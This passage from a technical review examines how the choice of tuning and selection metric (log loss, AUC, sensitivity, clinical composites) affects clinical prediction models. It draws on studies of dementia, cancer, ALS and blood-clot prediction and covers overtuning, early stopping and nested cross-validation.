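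These failures occurred when developers trained a model for thousands of steps to raise its score. Using RadGraph F1 only to choose among checkpoints trained on word probabilities is less risky, because those checkpoints have all learned to write ordinary reports and are unlikely to produce a string of keywords.

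## What happens when the tuning metric is changed on patient data

Delahunt and colleagues compared two selection criteria in their *Loa loa* search. *Loss function influence on hyperparameter optimization for observational healthcare prediction models* (Vereijken, Reps and colleagues, 2026) compares fifteen, using records from Dutch general practices. Its models make one prediction per patient, so there are no images or cells to combine. Within each task and algorithm, the models differ only in the hyperparameters that the metrics selected.

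### Three diseases and fifteen metrics

The records come from a database of about 350 practices. Vereijken and colleagues predicted three outcomes, all fairly rare:

| Outcome | Patients | Period | Patients who developed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia | 30,000 aged 55 to 84 | 5 years | 1,029 (3%) |
| Lung cancer | 173,373 aged 45 to 65 | 3 years | 1,065 (0.6%) |
| Colorectal cancer | 87,570 with anaemia | 1 year | 1,280 (1.5%) |

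The inputs were about 1,200 yes-or-no items covering age group, sex, and the diagnoses and drugs recorded in the previous year. The team used a single decision tree and three algorithms that each combine many trees: AdaBoost, gradient boosting and LightGBM.

They set aside a quarter of the patients for testing. They used three-fold cross-validation on the rest to try every combination of hyperparameters in a fixed grid, and picked the best combination fifteen times, once by each metric. They then retrained a model with each chosen combination on all the training patients. Three tasks, four algorithms and fifteen metrics gave 180 models.

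Slides from OHDSI (2026), an international network for research on health records, list the study's 15 tuning metrics. Five need no decision threshold: AUC, average precision (which summarises the precision-recall curve), log loss, the Brier score and mean absolute error. The other ten do: accuracy, balanced accuracy, sensitivity (which machine-learning developers call recall), specificity, precision, F1, F2, the geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity, kappa and the Matthews correlation. None is a clinical figure of merit such as net benefit or sensitivity at a fixed specificity. The study therefore tests how much the choice of tuning metric matters, but provides only indirect evidence on whether a metric derived from a clinical requirement would help.

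### Ranking and calibration

Tuning gradient boosting by log loss, the conventional choice, gave a model that was good at both ranking and calibration. For LightGBM, tuning by the Brier score gave the best ranking and calibration, and log loss and AUC were among the next best. Single decision trees reached an AUC of about 0.76, with similar calibration, whether the team tuned them by log loss, Brier score, AUC, average precision or the geometric mean.

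Models tuned by AUC often did not have the highest AUC on the test patients. This is weaker evidence against tuning by AUC than it seems, because if several metrics pick settings that are about equally good, which one ranks first on a test set of only 257 to 320 cases depends largely on chance.

For AdaBoost, by contrast, the three models with the best AUC were also the worst calibrated. They were tuned by AUC, average precision and sensitivity. All the other AdaBoost models were well calibrated, but their AUC was at least 10% lower.

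Good calibration is easy to achieve on the measure Vereijken and colleagues used, the average gap between predicted risk and observed frequency. A model that predicted a 1.5% risk of colorectal cancer for every patient with anaemia would have a gap of almost zero, but an AUC of 0.5. The well-calibrated AdaBoost models may simply have separated patients less.

Log loss was one of the metrics that led to an AdaBoost model with good calibration but poor ranking. This looks like the problem Berta and colleagues describe, in which selecting on raw loss rules out a model for errors that recalibration could remove. Recalibrating the three best-ranking models might have corrected their predicted risks while preserving their AUC, but the article doesn't describe doing this. Vereijken and colleagues call log loss a stable choice for AdaBoost when ranking and calibration both matter, which is hard to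 reconcile with the lower AUC.

### One patient, risks from 1.5% to 51%

Except for AdaBoost, models tuned on different metrics had mostly similar population-level figures, but their predictions for individual patients were often not close. Among the gradient boosting models for colorectal cancer, one patient's predicted risk ranged from 1.5% to 51%, depending on the tuning metric.

This is an example of predictive multiplicity, where models with similar overall performance make different predictions for the same people. *The added value of text from Dutch general practitioner notes* (Seinen, Kors and colleagues, 2023), which used the same database, explains that models can reach a similar AUC by getting different patients right. For example, two models that each find 70 of 100 sick patients may have only 40 of them in common. Seinen and colleagues measured multiplicity by the correlation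 between two models' predicted risks, which was mostly moderate to strong between models that used doctors' notes and models that used coded data. Some disagreement is reasonable in that case because the models had different information, whereas the models of Vereijken and colleagues all had the same information.

Two models can also rank patients in the same order but predict different risks. Boosting starts from a constant prediction and adds many small corrections, so with few corrections all the predicted risks stay near the average, even if the order is already good. The patient's lower figure of 1.5% is also the average risk in the colorectal cohort. The model that produced it may have predicted risks close to the average for everyone, or it may have ranked this patient differently from the other models. Recalibration could help in the first case but not in the second.

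Vereijken and colleagues also checked whether the models would lead to different decisions. In most cases, a model classified more than 70% of patients the same way as the AUC-tuned model for the same task and algorithm. They add that around 13,002 of the 43,342 lung cancer test patients would be classified differently, but this is 30% of the test set, the most that 70% agreement allows. Still, 70% agreement is low, since two models that each flagged a random 15% of patients would agree on about 75% of all patients. One decision tree classified every lung cancer patient as the AUC-tuned tree did, although their predicted risks differed noticeably.

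When models predict different risks for a patient, the decision changes only if the predictions fall on opposite sides of the decision threshold. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026) compared five modelling techniques on 6,087 patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*. They tuned every model by AUC, so only the technique varied. One patient's predicted risk ranged from 3% to 37% across the models, but doctors consider a clot possible at a risk of 2% or more, so every model led to the same decision. For another patient, two kinds of logistic regression predicted 1.1% and 2.8%, which would lead to different decisions.

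### How much risks vary when the metric stays the same

The range from 1.5% to 51% is strong evidence about tuning metrics only if predictions are otherwise stable. Vereijken and colleagues report no control in their main text in which the metric stayed the same and only the random seed or the cross-validation folds changed. The patient is also just one of 21,892 in the test set, and may be an extreme example.

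Other experiments show that the random seed alone can have a large effect. In *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning*, Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues (2022) trained the same neural network ten times on Stanford hospital records to predict emergency admissions within 30 days, changing only the seed. Overall performance hardly changed between runs, but the way the network ranked patients by risk did. For admissions due to diabetes, which were very rare, two runs ranked about a fifth of all pairs of patients in opposite orders. For emergency admissions of all kinds, the share was 3%, and averaging the outputs of several networks reduced it to 1%.

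Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, separated the effect of the seed from that of the training data. They trained each model 100 times on simulated patients, either with a new training sample each time or with the same sample and a new seed. For each test patient, they recorded the range that contained the middle 95% of the predicted risks. The table gives the width of that range, in percentage points, for patients with a true risk of 40% to 50%.

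| Model and number of training patients | New sample each time | Same sample, new seed |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 500 | 26 | 0 |
| Two-layer neural network, 500 | 49 | 14 |
| Logistic regression, 5,000 | 8 | 0 |
| Two-layer neural network, 5,000 | 15 | 9 |

Miller and Blume call the random seed and the training sample comparable sources of variation in neural networks' predictions. This was roughly true with 5,000 training patients, but with 500 the seed accounted for much less variation than the sample. At both sizes, the models' average log loss and accuracy were nearly the same from run to run. Miller and Blume also used real data on deaths after a heart attack, where predictions varied most for high-risk patients. Most of these patients were far above the 7% threshold, so the variation seldom changed a decision.

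Neither team tested boosted trees, so their figures cannot be subtracted from the range Vereijken and colleagues found. A tree grown on fixed data with fixed settings depends little on the seed. The folds are a more likely source of variation, because a different split can lead the search to choose different hyperparameters. A suitable control would tune by AUC fifteen times with different folds and compare each patient's range of risks with the range across the fifteen metrics. If the two were similar, the metric would not be the main cause.

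The AdaBoost result is harder to attribute to chance, because the gap in AUC was large and the scores were averages over three tasks.

### Thresholds, recall and the grid

The ten threshold-based metrics have a further weakness, because the team set the decision threshold during tuning at the prevalence of each outcome. This let them compare metrics on an equal footing but had no clinical basis. The lung cancer threshold was 0.6%, which implies that one missed cancer is as bad as about 165 false alarms. For dementia it was 3%, or about 32 false alarms per missed case. Vereijken and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold should ideally reflect the clinical decision.

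On the test patients, they instead set the threshold at each model's average predicted risk. For a model that overestimates everyone's risk, this threshold is higher than the one used in tuning. A model chosen for its F1 at the tuning threshold may not have the best F1 at the test threshold, which is another reason tuning by a metric did not always give the best result on that metric.

Tuning by recall alone is misleading because a model that flags everyone has perfect recall. With the threshold fixed at 1.5%, a model could flag every patient with anaemia by predicting a 2% risk for each, so the search favours settings that overestimate risk. Vereijken and colleagues found that tuning by recall often gave the highest recall but typically worsened AUC, calibration or precision. With AdaBoost, it produced one of the models that best ranked patients by risk, but also one of the worst calibrated.

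Accuracy has the opposite fault, since a model that flags nobody is 99.4% accurate when 0.6% of patients develop lung cancer. Vereijken and colleagues advise against tuning by recall, precision or accuracy alone, and suggest either maximising recall subject to a minimum precision or balancing several criteria.

The grid search may have exaggerated some differences. It can choose only hyperparameter combinations on the grid, so if two distant combinations are almost tied, a tiny difference in the metric can change the predicted risks a lot. All three tasks also used coded diagnoses from one database, with about 1,000 cases each. Results could differ with other inputs or more common outcomes.

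### Predicting when a patient needs a feeding tube

Some clinical decisions require an estimate of when an event will happen. In amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control the muscles, many patients eventually cannot eat enough and need a feeding tube placed through the abdominal wall. If the tube is placed late, it often fails to stop weight loss, and more patients die around the time of the procedure. Weinreich, McDonough and colleagues (2025), in *Optimised machine learning for time-to-event prediction in healthcare*, built a model to predict at diagnosis how many months will pass before a patient needs the tube. They defined the need as a loss of 5% of body weight.

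A common measure for such models is concordance, the probability that, of two patients, the one who needs the tube sooner also has the earlier predicted date. Adding six months to every date an accurate model predicts would not change its concordance, but a surgeon who relied on those dates would operate six months late.

Weinreich and colleagues therefore tuned their neural networks by a composite of median absolute error in months, weighted 3, and AUC, weighted 1, after putting both on a common scale. They did not use the error alone because models tuned this way had tended to be biased in one direction, which could reduce sensitivity. The median is also unaffected by how large the errors are in the half of patients with the worst predictions.

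When they tuned by concordance alone, which measures only ranking, neither concordance nor AUC improved significantly, and the error in months got worse. The main text reports this in one sentence without figures, so it is unclear how much smaller the error was with the composite. The result is evidence against tuning by ranking alone, but the main text does not compare the composite with ordinary validation loss, which might have done just as well.

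Comparing two finished models gives a better idea of the size of the effect. The team trained its best neural network and its best spline model, a more traditional survival model, on 3,000 European patients. The network had a concordance of 0.67 and an AUC of 0.75 for needing the tube within 12 months, and the spline model did not differ significantly on either. But the network's median error, 3.7 months, was significantly smaller than the spline model's. A developer choosing by concordance would have had little reason to prefer the network. The network's median error was 2.2 months in an outside group of 299 American patients and 3.4 months in another of 215 Swedish patients.

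These errors cover only patients who lost 5% of their weight while under observation, since the date of that loss is unknown for everyone else. Tuning by the error therefore leaves out patients who decline too slowly to reach 5% before their records end, although AUC and concordance can include some of them.

Krikella and Dubin (2026), in *A General Mixture Loss Function to Optimize a Personalized Predictive Model*, propose a similar composite measure for models fitted only to patients who resemble the one whose outcome is being predicted. The developer chooses how much weight to give ranking and calibration, then uses the combined measure to decide how many similar patients to include.

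### The case for ordinary prediction error

Selecting by ordinary validation loss also has experimental support. Dunias, Van Calster and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison of hyperparameter tuning procedures for clinical prediction models*, simulated patients with eight predictors, two of which had no effect. They varied the number of training patients and the share who were ill across nine scenarios, and repeated each scenario 500 times. In each run they tuned ridge regression, lasso, elastic net and random forests, and tested the models on 100,000 new patients. The first three are forms of logistic regression whose hyperparameters determine how strongly they shrink the predictors' coefficients towards zero.

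All the tuning procedures used the deviance, which is log loss multiplied by a constant. They differed in how they estimated it (by cross-validation, repeated cross-validation or resampling with replacement) and in how they used it to choose a model. Standard cross-validation chooses the setting with the lowest estimated loss. The popular one-standard-error rule instead chooses the simplest model whose loss is within one standard error of the lowest, because so small a difference may be noise.

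With 408 training patients, 30% of them ill, five-fold cross-validation gave these results:

| Model and rule | AUC | Calibration slope | Average error in predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge, lowest loss | 0.742 | 1.11 | 4.7 points |
| Ridge, one standard error | 0.742 | 2.05 | 8.1 points |
| Lasso, lowest loss | 0.741 | 1.05 | 4.7 points |
| Lasso, one standard error | 0.734 | 1.66 | 7.7 points |
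| Random forest, lowest loss | 0.725 | 1.14 | 7.2 points |
| Random forest, one standard error | 0.722 | 1.29 | 7.7 points |

The calibration slope is the factor by which one would have to stretch the predicted log-odds to match the outcomes, and it should be 1. A slope of 2 means that the predictions have about half their proper spread. With an average risk of 30%, a patient whose true risk is 10% would get a prediction of about 18%, and a patient whose true risk is 50% would get about 40%. A doctor who treats patients with a predicted risk of 15% or more would treat the first patient unnecessarily.

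Standard cross-validation gave the best calibration overall. Repeating it with new folds took more computing time but brought no clear benefit, and resampling with replacement did slightly worse. The differences between procedures shrank as the number of patients grew.

Dunias and colleagues found the same pattern in real data on ovarian tumours, using 338 women to develop the models and the other 5,576 to test them. For ridge regression with five-fold cross-validation, the one-standard-error rule raised the calibration slope from 1.26 to 2.33, while the AUC stayed at 0.779. The results for random forests were less clear. With ten-fold cross-validation, the predicted risks were too extreme under the standard rule (a slope of 0.70) and too narrow under the one-standard-error rule (1.35), which gave a slightly higher AUC. The models were developed on a single training sample, so the random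 forest result may be due to chance.

Because every procedure minimised the same loss, the simulation cannot show that log loss is a better criterion than AUC. But the ridge results suggest why AUC would be risky. The AUC was 0.742 under both rules, even though one set of predicted risks was compressed into much too narrow a range, so tuning by AUC would have given almost no basis for avoiding that setting.

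Tuning by AUC may have caused too much shrinkage in the blood clot study. Yusufujiang and colleagues tuned ridge regression this way, and it reached an AUC of 0.84, the same as ordinary logistic regression. But at the 2% threshold it flagged every patient, while ordinary logistic regression correctly cleared 31% of those without a clot. Shrinking predictions too far towards the average risk of 19% would have this effect, and would also explain why the ridge model slightly underestimated the higher risks.

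The simulation favours log loss in one respect, because Dunias and colleagues generated the outcomes from a logistic regression. Three of their four methods could therefore come close to the true risks, and a model that predicts the true risks is best at every threshold. Their results provide little evidence about the harder case of models A and B, where no candidate is close to the truth and the decision curves cross.

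### Where the choice made a material difference

Changing the selection rule had little effect on how well gradient boosting, LightGBM, ridge regression and the ALS networks ranked patients, but it clearly affected AdaBoost's ranking. The larger differences were in the predicted absolute risks and dates, which AUC and concordance do not measure.

These differences matter less to a practice that invites its 500 highest-risk patients for a scan. Two boosted models with the same AUC will often find a similar number of cancers, though they may invite different people. But tuning only for ranking may produce an unsuitable model when a doctor treats patients above a fixed risk or a surgeon has to schedule an operation, especially if the model relies on strong shrinkage and was trained on a few hundred patients. Some of these errors are easy to correct afterwards by recalibrating the risks or shifting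 all the predicted dates.

The most direct test would be to tune the same model once by validation loss and once by a figure of merit agreed with clinicians, then compare the two on new patients. None of these studies did this, though Vereijken and colleagues came closest. For gradient boosting and LightGBM, they found little reason to abandon log loss or the Brier score, but they did not judge any model by a requirement that a clinic had set.

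## Sampling noise, stopping rules and overfitting to the chosen metric

A developer who tunes a model to a clinic's requirement has to estimate how well the model meets it from the validation patients, who may be few. Clinical metrics usually use less information from each patient than a loss does, so on a small validation set they can lead to a worse choice of model than validation loss, even though they measure what the clinic needs.

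### Thirty sick patients and forty candidates

Log loss uses every patient's exact predicted risk, while sensitivity at a fixed threshold uses only the sick patients, and only which side of the threshold each one falls on. With *n* sick patients and a true sensitivity of *s*, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

which is 0.07 for 30 patients and a sensitivity of 0.80. A model that truly finds 80% of cases will often appear to find 73% or 87%.

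If the clinic fixes the specificity instead of the threshold, the developer has to estimate the threshold from the healthy patients, which adds a little noise. Suppose there are 300 healthy patients and the scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread. The standard error of sensitivity at 90% specificity then rises from 0.073 to 0.078. Using the AUC, which depends on the order of all the scores, the developer could detect the same improvement in separation with about a fifth fewer patients.

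Suppose the developer compares 40 candidates that all have a true sensitivity of 80% and make independent errors. The best of them will on average find 28.2 of the 30 sick patients, an apparent sensitivity of 94%, but it will find only 80% of sick patients in new data. Choosing it does no harm because the candidates are equally good, but anyone who relies on the 94% figure will expect too much of the model.

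The inflation is smaller for checkpoints from one training run. Neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights and mostly miss the same patients, so luck tends to raise or lower all their results together without favouring any one of them. If the errors in any two candidates' measured sensitivities have a correlation of *ρ*, the inflation is multiplied by roughly √(1 − *ρ*). At a correlation of 0.9, the best of the 40 would appear to reach about 0.85. Shared luck can still distort the reported figure, because all 40 sensitivities will be too high if the 30 patients happen to be easy to diagnose.

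The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the noise in Delahunt and colleagues' twin experiment. With about 17 women with twins in a validation fold, the standard error of a sensitivity of 0.80 is almost 0.10. If epochs 22 to 39 were equally good and their errors had a correlation of 0.9, the sensitivity of the best of these 18 checkpoints would still appear five or six percentage points higher than it was.

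### A steady criterion and an accurate one

When the candidates differ, noise can lead to selecting the worse one. Suppose one has a true sensitivity of 0.85 and another 0.80, again with independent errors. With 30 sick patients, choosing the model with the higher measured sensitivity, and breaking ties at random, picks the better candidate only about 70% of the time. With 300, it does so about 95% of the time.

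By comparison, a loss with hardly any noise that measures something slightly different might rank the better candidate first in 80% of such pairs, however large the validation set is. That loss would be the better criterion with 30 sick patients, equally reliable with about 80, and worse with 300. This is a trade-off between bias and variance, so no criterion is best for every size of validation set. Recalibrating the loss before comparing candidates can reduce its bias while keeping its variance fairly low.

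Rosset (1998) argued in *Ranking* that using the order of a model's scores helps to pick the better of two classifiers more efficiently. Rosset (2004) then found in *Model Selection via the AUC* that AUC could be a better selection criterion than the error rate, even when the goal was a low error rate. He attributed this to a trade-off between approximation error, which comes from using a different measure, and estimation error, which comes from limited data.

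*Proper Model Selection with Significance Test* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2008) describes how Rosset compared AUC and accuracy as criteria for choosing between two models. He trained both models on a tenth of a dataset and split the rest into 100 subsets. He counted the model with the higher average accuracy over the subsets as the better one, then checked how often each metric, computed on a single subset, picked that model.

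When Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on the census dataset that Rosset had used, AUC, the steadier measure, picked the better of two nearest-neighbour models 93% of the time and accuracy did so 65% of the time. But across five datasets and three algorithms, accuracy did better in 10 of 15 cases, AUC did better in four, and they tied in one.

They then switched to comparing averages over many subsets with a significance test, and allowed "no significant difference" as an answer. With separate data for selection and testing, selecting by accuracy was correct in 85% of cases on average when accuracy was the goal, compared with 52% for AUC and 47% for cross-entropy. For each of the other goals they tried, the goal metric itself was also the best selection criterion. They concluded that developers should always select by the metric they care about, unless that metric is not yet known.

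This conclusion holds for large validation sets. Each comparison was averaged over all the subsets and so drew on at least 2,400 cases, which removes most of the noise and leaves mainly the mismatch between metrics. In the version without significance tests, a single subset of the census data had only about 270 people.

Skalak, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2007), in *Classifier Loss Under Metric Uncertainty*, varied the size of the validation set. They trained about 2,000 models on each of 11 problems, two of them medical, and recalibrated every model with Platt scaling on 1,000 separate cases. For each of nine metrics, they selected the model that scored best on 100, 200, 500 or 1,000 validation cases and measured how far it fell short of the best available model on test data.

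With 100 or 200 validation cases, selecting by cross-entropy gave the best result for every target metric, including accuracy and F1. With 500 cases, selecting by AUC did as well on average. When the target was F1 and the validation set was not small, selecting by F1 worked best.

The accuracy results show the trade-off between bias and sampling noise clearly. Skalak and colleagues also selected models on the test set itself, which removes the sampling noise and leaves only the bias. Selecting by cross-entropy then gave the largest shortfall in accuracy of the criteria they plotted, but it was the best of them when validation sets were small.

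Calibration was important to this result. Without Platt scaling, selecting by cross-entropy rejected some models that ranked cases very well but gave poor probabilities, and its shortfall on ranking measures grew. The study did not include sensitivity at a fixed specificity or any other clinical requirement. Its validation sizes count all cases, so choosing a model using 200 patients, few of whom have the disease, could be much harder than using 200 cases from a balanced problem.

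### How often tuning ends with a worse model

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, examined noise on a much larger scale. They reanalysed seven public collections of tuning experiments that included both validation and test results. During a search, the setting with the best validation score changes from time to time. If *E* is the test error, and the minimum is taken over all the settings that held first place at some point, they define relative overtuning as

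$$\frac{E_{\text{final}}-E_{\min}}{E_{\text{first}}-E_{\min}}$$

For example, suppose the first setting has a test error of 20%, the leading setting later in the search has 15%, and the setting finally chosen has 17%. Relative overtuning is then 2/5, or 0.4, because the search lost two of the five percentage points it had gained. A value above 1 means the final setting has a higher test error than the first.

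About 60% of searches had no overtuning, but about 10% had an overtuning value above 1. These shares exclude the 38.5% of all searches in which tuning improved the test result by less than 0.001.

Schneider and colleagues looked more closely at 14,400 searches, each of which tried 500 random settings on 500, 1,000 or 5,000 cases. Log loss had about 25% higher odds of some overtuning than accuracy, but when overtuning occurred, it was less than half as large. AUC had twice the odds that accuracy had, and its overtuning, when it occurred, was about a fifth smaller. Accuracy may have had the lowest odds because settings often tie on it, so a new setting takes the lead less often.

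These experiments used the same metric to guide each search and to evaluate its result. The comparison therefore measures the noise in each metric, but not the bias that arises when the metric differs from the clinical goal. It supports the view that log loss limits the damage from noise, but it doesn't show that tuning by log loss gives the best AUC or sensitivity.

The choice of algorithm affected overtuning more than the choice of metric. The odds of overtuning were five times as high for CatBoost, a flexible method that combines many decision trees, as for elastic net regression. A developer who tunes boosted trees on a few hundred patients has more reason to worry about a noisy criterion than one who fits a regression.

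### Why early stopping reversed the ranking

A noisy metric causes an additional problem when it also decides when training ends. Apicella and colleagues compared using a metric only to select a model with also using it to stop training, on 26 tabular datasets and two image datasets. They trained networks with cross-entropy, C-Loss or PolyLoss. C-Loss limits how much a single badly wrong case can add to the loss, and PolyLoss adds a term to cross-entropy that depends on the probability given to the correct class. The target metric was accuracy, the Matthews correlation or macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

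For each run, they compared the selected checkpoint with the one that did best on the test data. The table gives the 95th percentile of the relative gap between the two, so the gap was at least this large in one run in twenty. It covers the tabular datasets, with cross-entropy as the training loss and macro-F1 as the target.

| Selection criterion | Full training, then selection | Early stopping with a patience of 20 epochs |
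|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 0.171 | 0.434 |
| Validation loss | 0.312 | 0.335 |

After full training, macro-F1 was clearly the safer criterion. With early stopping it was the more dangerous one.

The likely reason is that macro-F1 changes only when a prediction moves from one class to another, so on a small validation set it can stay the same for many epochs while the network improves. The stopping rule counted an epoch as progress only if macro-F1 exceeded its previous best, so epochs that tied the best score counted toward the patience limit.

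Sensitivity has the same weakness. Suppose a validation set has 30 sick patients, and the true sensitivity rises by 0.1 percentage points per epoch. Detecting one more patient adds 3.3 points, which takes about 33 epochs on average, so a patience of 20 epochs will often end training first. A lucky result in an early epoch can also end training too soon, because the next 20 epochs may fail to beat it. Cross-entropy usually falls slightly each epoch while the predictions are improving, which restarts the patience count.

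Full training removes this problem because the developer can choose a model from the whole run, including epochs after the flat stretches. Selecting by loss then does worse, probably because growing overconfidence raises the loss while the network's classifications are still improving. The loss reaches its minimum early with or without early stopping, which would explain why early stopping barely changed its gap.

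On the image datasets, cross-entropy training produced no such reversal. This may be because a larger validation set would shorten the flat stretches, but Apicella and colleagues did not vary validation set size separately.

The gaps overstate how much a better criterion could achieve. The comparison checkpoint is the one that scored highest on the test data, so part of its lead is luck that no validation method could predict. This luck inflates the gaps for both criteria, so the difference between the gaps is more informative than the size of either one.

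The first version of the paper favoured loss-based criteria more generally. It covered 52 tabular datasets and nine network sizes, with accuracy as the target, and reported how often the selected checkpoints were statistically indistinguishable from the best ones on the test data. After cross-entropy training with a patience of 10 epochs, this was true in 6.0% of cases when checkpoints were selected by validation loss and 0.4% when they were selected by validation accuracy. After full training, the figures were 5.6% and 2.6%.

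That count is a severe test because a selected checkpoint can never score higher than the one that did best on the test data. Even a very small shortfall becomes statistically significant if it occurs in most folds. The size of the gap is more useful to a clinic, which can tolerate a checkpoint slightly worse than the best one but not one that misses many more patients.

The first version's protocol also put short patience at a disadvantage. On the smallest dataset, which covered breast cancer, each network had 89 training cases and fewer than 20 validation cases. With batches of 64, an epoch had only two weight updates, so training could stop after 20 updates without progress, although the limit was 20,000 epochs. In a large image dataset, a single epoch can contain thousands of updates. A patience of 20 epochs therefore allows very different numbers of updates in different projects.

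Any single stopping point is also a compromise between patients. *Revisiting Tabular Deep Regression* (2026) trained networks on synthetic data in which some outcomes were much noisier than others. The networks began to overfit the noisy cases before they had finished learning the clean ones, so their predictions for the noisy cases were most accurate at an earlier epoch. Something similar may have happened in the twin detector, whose later checkpoints stopped detecting twins in very early pregnancy. Checking each group separately would reveal the conflict, but each group has fewer patients than the whole validation set, so its results are even noisier.

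### Making the comparison less noisy

The simplest remedy for the stopping problem is to train for the full number of epochs, save every checkpoint and choose one afterwards. For a run of 40 epochs, like the twin detector's, this takes little compute. If full training takes too much, the developer can stop by validation loss with a long patience and then use the clinical metric to choose among the saved checkpoints. The twin detector, for example, would have needed a patience of at least 17 epochs to reach its highest partial AUC.

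Cross-validation helps when choosing hyperparameters because every patient contributes to the comparison. Schneider and colleagues found that five-fold cross-validation reduced the odds of overtuning by about a quarter compared with a single validation set, and that repeating it five times with new folds reduced them by almost 40%. Using 5,000 cases instead of 500 nearly halved the odds.

This is compatible with the simulation by Dunias and colleagues, in which repetition had no clear benefit. They mostly tuned regularised regressions by log loss, where overtuning tends to be mild. Repetition should help more with boosted trees tuned by a clinical metric.

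An option that takes less compute is to draw a new random split for each hyperparameter setting, so that no setting is chosen just because it suits one group of validation patients. In the data of Schneider and colleagues, this reduced overtuning when developers used a single validation split and AUC, but increased it slightly over all metrics and splitting methods combined.

### Pooling the folds

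Cross-validation produces a separate model for each fold, and a clinical metric computed on one fold can be very unstable. Delahunt and colleagues therefore pool the validation scores from all folds after aligning the control patients' scores, as they did with the uncoagulated samples in the *Loa loa* experiment.

For each fold *k*, they compute the median *m<sub>k</sub>* of the control scores and their spread *σ<sub>k</sub>*. They then choose a common median *m* and spread *σ*, for instance 0.3 and 0.2, and replace every score *s* in the fold with

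$$s'=m+\sigma\,\frac{s-m_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Suppose the control scores have a median of 0.2 and a spread of 0.1 in one fold, and a median of 0.4 and a spread of 0.2 in another. A score of 0.4 in the first fold and 0.8 in the second are both two spreads above the median, so both become 0.7. Because score distributions are often lopsided, the team measures the spread separately above and below the median. The team converts the scores of positive cases in the same way but does not use them to set the conversion.

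If each of the twin detector's five folds had 17 women with twins, pooling them would give 85 and reduce the standard error of a sensitivity of 0.80 from almost 0.10 to 0.04. Averaging the five separate sensitivities would reduce the noise by a similar amount without any rescaling. But pooling lets the developer set one threshold on all the controls instead of five thresholds, each on a fifth of them. This matters at high specificities, where only a few controls lie above the threshold.

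The method assumes that a given distance above the control median means the same thing in every fold. Matching the median and spread does not ensure this at the extremes, where a clinic that needs 98% specificity would set its threshold. Delahunt and colleagues note that rescaling has little effect when scores already cluster at 0 and 1, as they often do in overconfident networks. Pooled results also describe five models together, and a threshold chosen on the common scale must be converted to the scale of the model that the clinic will use.

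### Smoother versions of the metric

Some metrics stay close to the clinical requirement but vary less by chance. Partial AUC, for example, averages sensitivity over a range of specificities, so one patient crossing a threshold affects it less than sensitivity at exactly 90% specificity. But partial AUC still depends on few patients, because if 300 are healthy, only the 30 of them with the highest scores set the thresholds between 90% and 100% specificity.

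Averaging a metric over several neighbouring epochs and choosing the middle of the best stretch protects against a single lucky epoch. It helps less against luck that lasts for many epochs, which is common because neighbouring checkpoints make similar errors.

*An Improved Model Selection Heuristic for AUC* (Wu, Flach and Ferri, 2007) modifies AUC to take into account how far apart patients' scores are. Ordinary AUC gives full credit whenever a sick patient scores higher than a healthy one, whether by 0.001 or by 0.5. The paper argues that ignoring the size of the difference can lead to overfitting the validation set, because a tiny lead may easily disappear in another sample.

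However, like the Fisher distance, such a metric can change merely because a network becomes more confident. A developer who uses it to compare checkpoints should therefore first put the checkpoints' scores on a common scale, for example by recalibrating them.

Another option is to choose a candidate that ranks somewhat below the top on validation data. Schneider and colleagues describe a 1997 proposal by Ng that does this after estimating how many candidates one can compare before overfitting sets in. It worked well on very noisy synthetic data but was too cautious when there was less noise.

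### Measuring the selected model

Even a good selection method leaves the winning model's validation score too high, so the developer needs other patients to measure how well the model works. When there are too few patients for a separate test set, the developer can use nested cross-validation. An outer loop sets aside one fold for testing, and an inner loop chooses the hyperparameters, checkpoint and threshold using only the remaining patients. The developer then tests the resulting model on the outer fold. The developer repeats this for every outer fold, so each patient is used once to test a model chosen without their data.

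In the example of the 40 equally good candidates, the selected candidate would still score about 94% in the inner loop, but the outer folds would average 80%. The nested loops require considerable computation. With five outer folds, five inner folds and 40 hyperparameter settings, the developer has to train 1,000 models before refitting the chosen ones.

In each of five folds, *A Benchmark for Early-stage Parkinson's Disease Detection from Speech* (2026) keeps the checkpoint with the highest validation AUC and chooses the threshold that gives the highest F1 on the validation set. It applies both unchanged to the held-out test fold, so the test results are free of selection bias. It also repeats the training with five random seeds and reports the mean and standard deviation, which shows how much the results vary by chance. However, choosing the threshold by F1 does not account for the harms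 of a missed or false diagnosis.

The outer folds protect only against choices made inside the inner loop. Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters*, point out that developers often try different ways of preparing the data, such as filling in missing values, without realising that this is also tuning. If they keep the preparation that works best across all patients, the final estimate will be too optimistic, even if they tune the algorithm correctly. The same happens when a developer tries several clinical metrics, such as sensitivity at 90% specificity, partial AUC and net benefit, and keeps whichever makes the model look best.

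Nested cross-validation evaluates a procedure for building models, because each outer fold may lead to different hyperparameters. The developer then repeats the procedure on all the patients to obtain the model for the clinic. An untouched test set evaluates that specific model, provided the developer doesn't change it after seeing the result. Some reuse of a test set may do little harm in practice. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis of Kaggle machine-learning competitions by Roelofs and others, which found little evidence of substantial overfitting even though contestants repeatedly checked their models against the same public test data.

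Keeping patients for testing leaves fewer for training and model selection, but a small test set gives only imprecise estimates. If a model finds 24 of 30 sick patients in the test set, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 63% to 90%. This result casts doubt on a validation sensitivity of 94%, but it does not establish that the model finds at least three quarters of cases.

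## Changing the training loss instead of the selection criterion

Selecting by a clinical metric works only if at least one candidate is good enough for the clinic. In Luu and colleagues' work on brain scans, the default network hardly responded to most of the smallest lesions, so the team changed the training loss. Developers can also build other clinical requirements into the loss. The requirement then influences every training step, and training may reach a model that ordinary cross-entropy would never have produced. But most clinical requirements are counts or rankings, which have no usable gradient.

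### Smooth stand-ins for counts

The usual solution is to replace the count with a smooth approximation, which machine-learning researchers call a surrogate. To count the sick patients whom a model flags at a threshold *t*, one adds 1 for each sick patient above it and 0 for each one below. A surrogate adds fractions instead:

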